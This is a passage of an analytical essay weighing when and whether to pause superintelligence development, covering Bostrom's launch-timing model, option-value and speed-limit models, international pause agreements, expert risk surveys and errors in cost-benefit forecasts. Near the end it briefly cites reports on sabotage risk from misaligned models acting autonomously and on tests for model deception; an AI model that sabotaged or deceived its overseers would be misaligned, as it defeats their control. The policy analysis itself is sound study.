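The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström credits Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, and Bostrom's new paper horrified him. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström points out that Bostrom recommends an immediate launch in some cases even at a 95% risk. That is true only of the version without discounting, and only if safety research achieves nothing. But Häggström's main objection applies to lower risks too. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of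 an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

Häggström also insists on informed consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper, an omission Häggström calls shockingly elitist.

Jan Kulveit, another critic, argued in the comments that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a planner decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that patients normally make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help them no matter who decides. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from ideal, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to nudge it.

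This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result, because a company that launches superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who haven't consented. The risks people would accept also affect the calculation. If most people really would refuse a 1% risk for a thousand-year life, they are far more risk-averse than Bostrom assumes, and the best launch dates would be much later. Some might change their minds after thinking about it, but that would need evidence.

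The average also hides large conflicts of interest. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the simple version of his formula, without discounting, implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching sooner. He adds that love for relatives probably has little net effect, since old people care about their grandchildren but young people care about their grandparents.

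That discussion assumes that everyone will get the new medicine. A commenter asked what happens if only about 3,000 billionaires do. Average life expectancy would then barely rise, and everyone else would run the risk of extinction without any benefit. In a less extreme case, where a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years. Launching would raise the average at any risk of extinction below 77%, even though nine in ten people would be worse off. Bostrom says that questions about who benefits, as opposed to when, are outside the scope of his paper.

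Other commenters thought Bostrom had neglected better ways to stay alive. The paper accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. In the five-year scenario above, if death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI existed, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1. But the paper never estimates how likely such treatments are without superintelligence, and one critic found this omission strange given how detailed Bostrom's model of the pace of safety research was.

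Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that progress so far has been slow. He thinks there is a decent chance that cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, already works, but hardly anybody signs up for it. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which would be another reason to place any pause as late as possible. The critic still seems right to ask for a probability. Even a one in four chance of a large medical advance within 20 years would noticeably reduce what most people under 60 stand to lose by waiting.

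Other commenters complained that the model includes no outcome worse than death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, and some people would rather die. Adding that possibility would lower the acceptable risk, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely it is.

If a model gives an optimal delay of three years, it doesn't follow that the launch will be postponed forever. A commenter objected that rerunning the model later would always give another three years. But the risk falls during the wait, so the best launch date stays the same, and rerunning the model after one year would give a delay of two years.

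### Which inputs decide the answer

Bostrom advises readers not to focus on the exact numbers. The model is more useful for finding out which disagreements are worth having. The table starts from the second model with a 20% risk and a 10% yearly cut and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Life expectancy after launch is 14,000 years, not 1,400 | 5 months |
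| Initial risk is 5% | None |
| Initial risk is 50% | 9.4 years |
| Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | None |
| Research cuts the risk by 50% a year | 2.6 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| People have 80 years left without superintelligence, not 40 | 6.6 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 29 years |

Raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to 14,000 changes the date by three months, so enthusiasts and sceptics gain little here by arguing about which is right. Counting future generations changes the date by decades. More evidence about AI won't settle whether to count them, and two people who disagree about that should expect to disagree about a pause even if they share every forecast.

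The initial risk and the pace of safety research are factual matters, at least in principle. Experts have argued about the initial risk for years and have given many estimates. There are far fewer estimates of how much safer a year of waiting would make AI. But in this model, even a person who is sure that the risk is 50% needs such an estimate to tell whether to launch today or wait nine years.

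## What a delay buys and what it costs

A delay can reduce the danger from AI in two ways. Researchers may learn how to make the next system safer, which is the benefit included in Bostrom's models. They may also find out how dangerous the system is before anyone takes an irreversible step. This second benefit, a form of option value, can justify a delay even when the technology will probably turn out well.

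### Waiting before an irreversible step

Suppose a government must decide whether companies may adopt a new AI system this year or next. Using the system is worth 10 units a year if it is harmless and does a net 20 units of damage a year if it is harmful. The government puts the chance of harm at 25% and will know by next year whether the system is harmful. Once companies have adopted the system, nobody can get rid of it. The numbers are invented, and the example covers only two years.

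The expected value of a year of use is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20, or 2.5 units, so adopting the system now is worth 5 over the two years. If the government waits, it gets nothing this year, but next year it will allow the system only if it is harmless, which gives an expected value of 0.75 × 10, or 7.5. Waiting is therefore better, even though the system is probably harmless and adopting it now has a positive expected value.

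Delaying gives up the 2.5 units expected this year. In return, it removes a 25% chance of being stuck with a loss of 20 next year, so the option value of waiting is 5. If the government could withdraw a harmful system, adopting now would be worth 2.5 + 7.5, or 10, and there would be no reason to wait.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy, in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

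In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to give it up, and the damage in a sector would be one to five times what it produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy introduces the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

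That result is for a technology that raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman call it paradoxical that faster growth favours slower adoption. One reason is their assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If the possible damage is small compared with the sector's output, the result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

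The 40-year figure is not a forecast. The formula works only if growth stays below the discount rate (4% in the example), so it doesn't apply to the tenfold acceleration that Barnett considers possible. It also treats a postponed benefit as only slightly smaller, which is wrong for a patient who dies before it arrives. The model's more robust finding is that companies adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage.

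### Where the learning comes from

In both examples, people learn simply because time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. They defend this as a simplification because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave learning through early adoption to future work.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) compares "lab learning," in which harm can be discovered without people using the system, with learning by doing, in which it is discovered only through use. Under learning by doing, more use makes discovery more likely, and a government that delays adoption for a year learns nothing about the harm in that time.

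The table applies both assumptions to the government's decision. In the second column, the chance of discovering a harm during the first year equals the share of companies that adopt the system.

| Choice this year | Value if time reveals the harm | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Three quarters of companies adopt, irreversibly | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| All companies adopt, irreversibly | 5 | 5 |
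| All companies adopt, reversibly | 10 | 10 |

Waiting is the best irreversible policy in the first column and the worst in the second. Even in the second column, holding some companies back is worthwhile, because they can still stay out if the others discover a harm.

Learning by doing can also give a pessimistic government a reason to allow the system. If the chance of harm were 35%, each year of use would lose 0.5 units on average, so a government that expected to learn nothing would never allow it. But letting slightly under half of companies adopt the system would be worth about 1 unit over the two years, because after a year without bad news it would be worthwhile to let the rest adopt it too.

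Robin Hanson claims that people learn little during a pause, and for some harms he is probably right. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term and still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

Hanson's claim is weaker when the risk is a loss of control. A laboratory may learn a great deal by studying a model before selling it. A pause on more capable systems also leaves existing ones in use, and people go on learning from those. As Belrose points out, they can't learn much about a system nobody has built, but a laboratory can build one to study without releasing it.

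Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, which a government can observe and then respond to. Learning by doing is poorly suited to catastrophes that nobody could undo.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Both kinds of learning probably happen at once. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore combines them in a model of a company that irreversibly scales up a technology. Compared with society, the company cares less about the harm or gains more from success. It may also know more about the danger than its regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how much more.

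They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses the evidence it has to work out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. The company may go more slowly. New evidence can raise or lower how much further scaling the regulator allows, and a pause is the case in which it allows none.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much its interests differ from society's in the ways the model allows. If the company knows nothing extra and goes up to the limit, the regulator gets the path it would have chosen anyway. If the company stops short, it may have seen a danger the regulator missed. Society minds the harm more than the company does, so it should also prefer that the company stop.

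They also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to switch to a better rule later. This partly answers the worry that a pause might never end, because a regulator acting for society would want to raise the limit when the evidence improved. Hanson, however, doubts that committees behave that way.

The proof doesn't determine how high the limit should be. To set it, the regulator needs the same uncertain estimates of danger and benefit as before. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out competitors beyond the regulator's reach who could overtake that company.

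Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. The lack of harm is weak evidence, since even with a 10% risk of catastrophe, there would have been a 90% chance of avoiding one. What people learned is a better argument, because it suggests that learning by doing was very valuable.

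### Risk per month and risk per step

Slowing down gives people more time to learn, but it can expose them to a danger for longer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from step risk, and *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* applies the distinction to AI. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable. Step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't depend on how long people wait for it.

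AI development may carry both a risk that grows with time and a risk that comes with each new step. A dangerous model that is already running could do harm in any month, and training a stronger one adds a new danger. Suppose AI has ten more steps to go, each step carries a 1% risk, and each month between steps carries a 0.2% risk. At one step a month, the risks add up to about 12%. At one step every three months, they add up to about 16%, because the steps are just as dangerous and the exposure lasts 20 months longer. The slower path is safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the risks. If safety research during that time halved both kinds of risk, the slower path's total would fall to about 8%.

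Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more broadly in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any dangerous technology exists, halting progress isn't safe, and further progress can reduce the danger by bringing protective technology sooner. Progress also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for safety. The paper finds that the rate of technological progress that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

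This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against slowing AI for a few years, since AI may already be advancing faster than the safest rate. The argument is also about technology in general, but a government could slow the most capable AI while speeding up vaccines or safety research.

### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has proposed four ways to pace a leading laboratory:

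- The laboratory temporarily stops improving its most capable models and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
- It reserves minimum shares of its computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%.
- It does its AI research with models that are, for example, nine months behind its best.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe, and each company must keep its own contribution below a cap, for example 1% a month.

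The group also estimates that if the leading laboratories stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. A government might therefore want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that no advance will come more than a year late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines whether a government can keep both promises. The difficulty, according to Gan, is that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

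His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A system of outside risk assessments would reduce that to about 40%. Gan treats such a system as equivalent to a year's pause at the start. He calculates that, for the pause to reduce the risk this much, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort must remove about 8% of all later risk.

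Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. A laboratory that did nothing else would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in all. The government can allow 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of nothing but safety work would not be enough, and no policy could keep both promises.

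Gan then describes a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. For a year, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research. In the scenario, its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples by the end of the year. The laboratory can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Every advance arrives exactly a year late. If research is between 57% and 69% as productive as he assumes, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

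| Plan | Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% of computing power on safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

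Under the first plan, customers would get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13% because services are worth so much more afterwards, so that figure understates how severe the delay would feel. The last two rows also show the value of better evidence, since a government that could rule out productivity below 100% could keep both promises with less than a third of the loss.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance. That is a large improvement, but it leaves far more risk than the plans in the table.

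All these figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says they are not estimates. Others put the risk at full speed much lower. Gan reruns the scenario with that risk at 25%, 10% and 5%, and the productivity needed stays the same as long as the cap is lowered in proportion. The cap also allows a high total risk. In the scenario it works out at roughly 5% a month for three companies together, and 30 months at that level would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plans have a much lower total risk because they stay far below the cap until near the end.

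The results also depend on early safety research staying useful for later models. If half of its value is lost, the year-long plan needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later suggests that the pause should then start later. In Gan's scenario, the timing matters only if early knowledge fades and research also becomes much more productive as models improve. Even then, starting a year-long pause in month nine instead of immediately lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

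### Computing power that grows during a pause

A pause may reduce total risk even if safety research achieves nothing during it, as long as computing power keeps growing. The current model continues to create state risk during the pause, but the laboratory has more computing power when work resumes and moves faster through the later stages. It therefore spends less time with its most dangerous models, and the risk this avoids may exceed the risk added by waiting. If computing power stays constant, the pause only adds risk.

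In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk by almost five percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during it. This is because the model sitting idle in the laboratory is still fairly safe at that stage. A pause starting after about month 13 raises the total risk, because the laboratory is holding a much more dangerous model while it waits.

Unlike a pause, a steady slowdown lengthens every stage, including the dangerous ones. If the laboratory permanently reserves more computing power for customers and safety, and safety research has no effect, the risk rises by about five points. Requiring the laboratory to do its research with old models raises it by about 17 points, because that rule slows progress most near the end.

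The benefit from catching up quickly depends on the assumption that making the same advance in half the time is no more dangerous. Belrose's worry about sudden jumps is a reason to doubt this. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, a burst of progress after a pause could increase the risk. An early pause is much more promising if researchers use it to learn something than if it mainly speeds up the later stages.

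### Pausing alone

Gan's calculation of the two promises treats the rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and keeps developing AI. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because at first about 80% of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes.

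The leader therefore has some room to pause alone. In the scenario, the global risk is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for a year and uses the freed computing power for safety, and to 27% if both countries pause for a year, so an agreement adds little in the first year. Its main advantage is that it lets the countries pause for longer without either falling behind.

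These figures hold only if the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI for defence. A joint two-year pause then leaves a 7% risk. If the follower's programme instead runs to the end, the same pause leaves a 79% risk. The benefit of a pause therefore depends heavily on what the first country does after it finishes, which nobody knows.

A domestic cap on risk can even increase global risk. In one of Gan's comparisons, the risk from the leader's own AI falls from 75% to 65% under the cap, but the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in the process, which lets a less careful follower catch up while both have very dangerous systems. The case for a national cap therefore depends partly on what foreign laboratories will do, which the 8% in the earlier table does not account for.

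### When rivals would rather stop

Even countries that believe a catastrophe would be very bad might keep racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. In this invented example, being first to superintelligence is worth 10 units, so two equally matched countries that both race can each expect 5. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do, except in the first row of the table, where it stays at 10%.

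| What the other country does | Gain from racing | Added risk from racing | Stop if a catastrophe would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races anyway, and a second racer adds no risk | 5 | None | No amount is enough |
| Races anyway | 5 | 5 points | 100 |
| Pauses anyway | 10 | 10 points | 100 |
| Stops if and only if you do | 5 | 15 points | 33 |

If each country would lose more than 100 in a catastrophe, both should stop even without an agreement. If the loss would be between 33 and 100, both would be better off with a joint pause, but each would gain by cheating on it. If the loss would be below 33, each would rather race.

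*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) describes a situation that resembles the first row. A catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, whoever caused it, so the harm to a country is the same whether it races or waits and doesn't affect its choice. Tan concludes that fear of a larger catastrophe won't restrain a race that is already under way. He suggests making developers liable for the harm and making the winner share the prize. Sharing could work even in the first row, since a country that will get half the prize either way gains nothing by racing.

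*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful result because each country's own decision affects the risk. If leaders think a loss of control would be bad enough, a joint pause serves each country's own interest. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level, and it weakens when coming second is less disastrous. With some parameter values, each country will pause only if it trusts the other to. The paper judges that the conditions for a pause are still fairly limited today but are improving as people take the danger more seriously.

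Tan's argument holds for a rival that will race whatever happens, but it is much less convincing when the rival might slow down in response. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which reports that exchange, models two companies in this position. While the danger is low, each wants to continue whatever the other does. Once it is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by a predictable point, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and then have good reason to stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

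Better monitoring doesn't always help, because each company would like to stop second, and faster news makes it easier to wait for the other to stop first. If each thinks the other is quite likely to be reckless and never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race on, so a credible public commitment could make a large difference.

### How long an agreement holds

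Even an agreement that both countries want may become harder to keep over time. During a pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but computing power continues to grow, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two years.

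The other country has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. As the time shrinks, inspectors have to look harder, and eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. If the two countries also do the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months, because cooperation is then safer and worth more. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

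Countries that are closer in computing power have less time to react. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the basic inspection cost. This is awkward for negotiators because two nearly equal countries need an agreement more than a country far ahead does, but have more trouble keeping one.

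Gan had no evidence for the values he assumed governments place on winning and surviving, so the dates are only illustrations. They also change drastically when he uses the scenario's own risks, which are much higher than the ones he first gave the governments. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the follower knows the leader would let it cheat rather than restart, because a race would be so deadly.

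The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's reasoning, a five-year pause would need either very cheap inspections or limits on both computing power and the models trained with it. If computing power stopped growing, a country that cheated in the fifth year would need as long to catch up as one that cheated in the first.

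## How case-by-case analysis goes wrong

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe in his scenario from other people's judgments, and Bostrom tried several starting risks because he had no measurement. Critics of case-by-case analysis say that a calculation based on guesses is still a guess, even if the mathematics is careful. They can also point to dams, railways and pollution rules, where analysts had far more data than anyone has about AI and still got the numbers wrong.

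### The spread of the estimates

The most quoted figure for catastrophe comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard University event answered a slightly reworded version of one of the survey's questions.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts answered a narrower question twice, once for a world where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant and once for a world where it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, charts another survey of experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

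| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience | Almost the same | Mean 50.5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | Median 10% |
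| MIT and Queensland experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differed. The panel's median for the years up to 2030 was 1% even with rapid progress, far below the 21.5% in the last row, but harm can be catastrophic without killing 800 million people. In addition, the people at Harvard had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers.

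Individuals differ even more. The estimates in Scribner's list range from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI researcher Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said 10% to 20% and added that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports an insider's estimate for the next ten years alone. The panel's median expert put the chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, even if progress is rapid.

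The choice between the median and the mean in the 2023 survey can reverse a decision. Suppose a country gains 1 unit if it races to superintelligence and nothing goes wrong, loses *C* if there is a catastrophe, and gets nothing if it stops. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, it should stop when *C* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. This threshold is 19 with the median of 5%, but only about 5 with the mean of 16.2%.

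*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15%, a figure inferred from two findings: between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and an earlier survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Neither finding implies 15%, though 15% happens to be close to the mean. The mean is the right average for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to have the correct probability. The median reduces the influence of careless answers, but also that of well-informed people who think the danger is large.

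Katja Grace, who has led this survey four times since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. Better methods would measure researchers' beliefs more accurately, but they wouldn't establish whether those beliefs are right. The form of the question also affects the answers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when British researchers asked AI researchers an open question about their worries, the answers were mostly about more immediate social problems. This is compatible with the 5%, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still mention misinformation first.

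Finding the best expert wouldn't remove the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for AI research benchmarks was mostly accurate. Three quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. But predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting extinction, so their success with benchmarks is only weak evidence that their risk forecasts are accurate.

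The panel's two scenarios come closer to what a government needs, because they compare the risk at different speeds. But the government can't treat the gap between 2% and 10% as the benefit of slowing down. AI might progress slowly because it is hard to improve, and that world may differ from one where governments hold back companies that could go faster. Progress could also speed up again as soon as the restriction ended.

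Researchers can have a view about policy without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The spread in researchers' probability estimates is a good reason to distrust a recommendation that works at 15% and fails at 5%, but not one that holds from 2% to 50%.

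### What follows from not knowing

Tyler Cowen thinks people should give up on such estimates. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he writes that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of AI either. He concludes that every specific story about the distant future is unlikely, including the one where AI kills everyone. He also suspects that long arguments about the future make people more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how a complicated new world would work.

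Cowen anticipates being asked whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. Americans have lived through an unusually long period of safety and slow technological change, and he expects it to end whatever they decide about AI. He therefore thinks they should ask what they will get in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI offers immense benefits, and he favours going ahead while people work on making it safe.

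Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People wouldn't know what was going to happen, and that uncertainty shouldn't reassure them.

Alexander considered three ways to rescue Cowen's argument. One is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so the base rate is low. But the base rate depends on the reference class, and he could just as easily cite the earlier human species that disappeared after more intelligent ones arrived.

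Another mistake is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give extinction a 1% chance because it is one of them. The result then depends on how finely you divide the other outcomes. If aliens were visiting Earth, you could halve your estimate of the danger by thinking of another hundred harmless reasons for their visit.

The last mistake is to assume that the danger is zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compared this with the early weeks of Covid, when people treated the lack of studies on human transmission as evidence that the virus didn't spread between humans.

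These replies refute the inference from ignorance to safety. But Alexander's own rule, to say 50% when you know nothing, is not much better. If you give 50% to "AI kills everyone" because you know nothing, you should also give 50% to "AI makes everyone rich" and 50% to "AI changes very little", and these can't all be right. He didn't use the rule for AI, but gave 33% after thinking about it for a long time. Later in 2023 he said about 20%, so even one careful person's estimate can move a lot within a year.

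Cowen's best point is that the alternative to AI is uncertain too, but his agnosticism should then apply to both sides. Yet he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation isn't available. He also worries that waiting would leave the world with a more Chinese version of AI. If nobody can make forecasts like these, he loses much of his case for going ahead. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* made a similar point, arguing that radical uncertainty should temper both optimism and pessimism.

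### How wrong the official numbers have been

After a project is built or a rule is enforced, researchers can measure the errors in its cost-benefit analysis by comparing the forecast with the results. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester did this in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) for 2,062 public investments, including railways, roads, dams and power plants. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower. Railways cost about 40% more than forecast and delivered about a third less benefit.

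These errors compound. If planners expect a railway's benefits to be 1.5 times its costs, and it goes as badly as the average one, the real ratio is 1.5 × 0.66 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.7, so the costs exceed the benefits. To break even after errors of this size, the railway would have needed a forecast ratio of about 2.1.

Analysts of regulations have tended to make a different mistake, overestimating total costs. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts for 28 regulations with later assessments of their costs. Forecasters had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. But for the American environmental and workplace safety rules, estimates of cost per unit were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too low about as often as too high. The overestimates of total cost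 therefore don't clearly support more regulation.

The difference arises because many rules achieved less than planned. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install a filter at $1 million each, and only 60 do. The total cost is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the forecast price per filter was right. But the rule also removes only about 60% of the expected pollution, so each dollar removes about as much pollution as forecast. New technology did make some rules cheaper per unit, especially those that gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose how to respond.

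It is hard to say which way an analysis of an AI pause is likely to err. If companies evade the pause, or would have slowed down anyway, both its costs and its benefits will be smaller than forecast. Like the promoter of a railway, a laboratory may overstate the benefits of its next model, and a government may overstate those of its safety programme.

Neither study shows that a general rule would have done better. A government that built every railway would have wasted even more money, and one that built none would have missed the good ones. Flyvbjerg and Bester want to fix the method, partly by adjusting each new forecast to reflect how similar projects turned out, much as GiveWell adjusts an estimate with a prior. This correction works for railways because people have built hundreds of them, but there is no comparable record for AI pauses.

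### When the analysis itself is wrong

In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The mistake was in their model, so better arithmetic would not have helped.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* why mistakes like this matter most when an analysis reports a tiny risk. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. That is the probability if their argument is sound. The full probability of disaster is

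P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physicists' safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the experiment has a one in ten thousand chance of causing the disaster. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in ten million, a hundred times the one in a billion that the physicists reported. Checking their calculation to another decimal place would be pointless, but finding an independent argument for safety could help a lot. Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract scientific papers, and flaws in published work are far more common than one in a billion.

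A flaw in the argument that an experiment is safe doesn't show that the experiment is dangerous. If the argument is wrong, people have to fall back on whatever else they know. A flawed proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge fall. Anyone who cites the chance of a flaw as a reason for alarm still has to say how likely the disaster would be without the argument.

The objection also has much less force at the probabilities most people give for AI. Suppose an analyst reports a 5% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the risk could be anything from zero to 20%. The overall risk is then between 4.5% and 6.5%, so the possible flaw barely changes the decision. A possible flaw matters much more if a laboratory claims that its safeguards have reduced the risk to one in a million, or if an advocate of a treaty claims that it has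 practically no chance of leading to tyranny.

Doing several analyses reduces this problem only if they can fail independently. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both rely on the same test of whether a model is deceiving people, and that test doesn't work, then both arguments are flawed.

### Analysts with something to gain

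AI companies assess the danger of their own products. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from autonomous actions by the company's misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 covered the dangers of misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report, the misalignment analysis was the most formal of the three.

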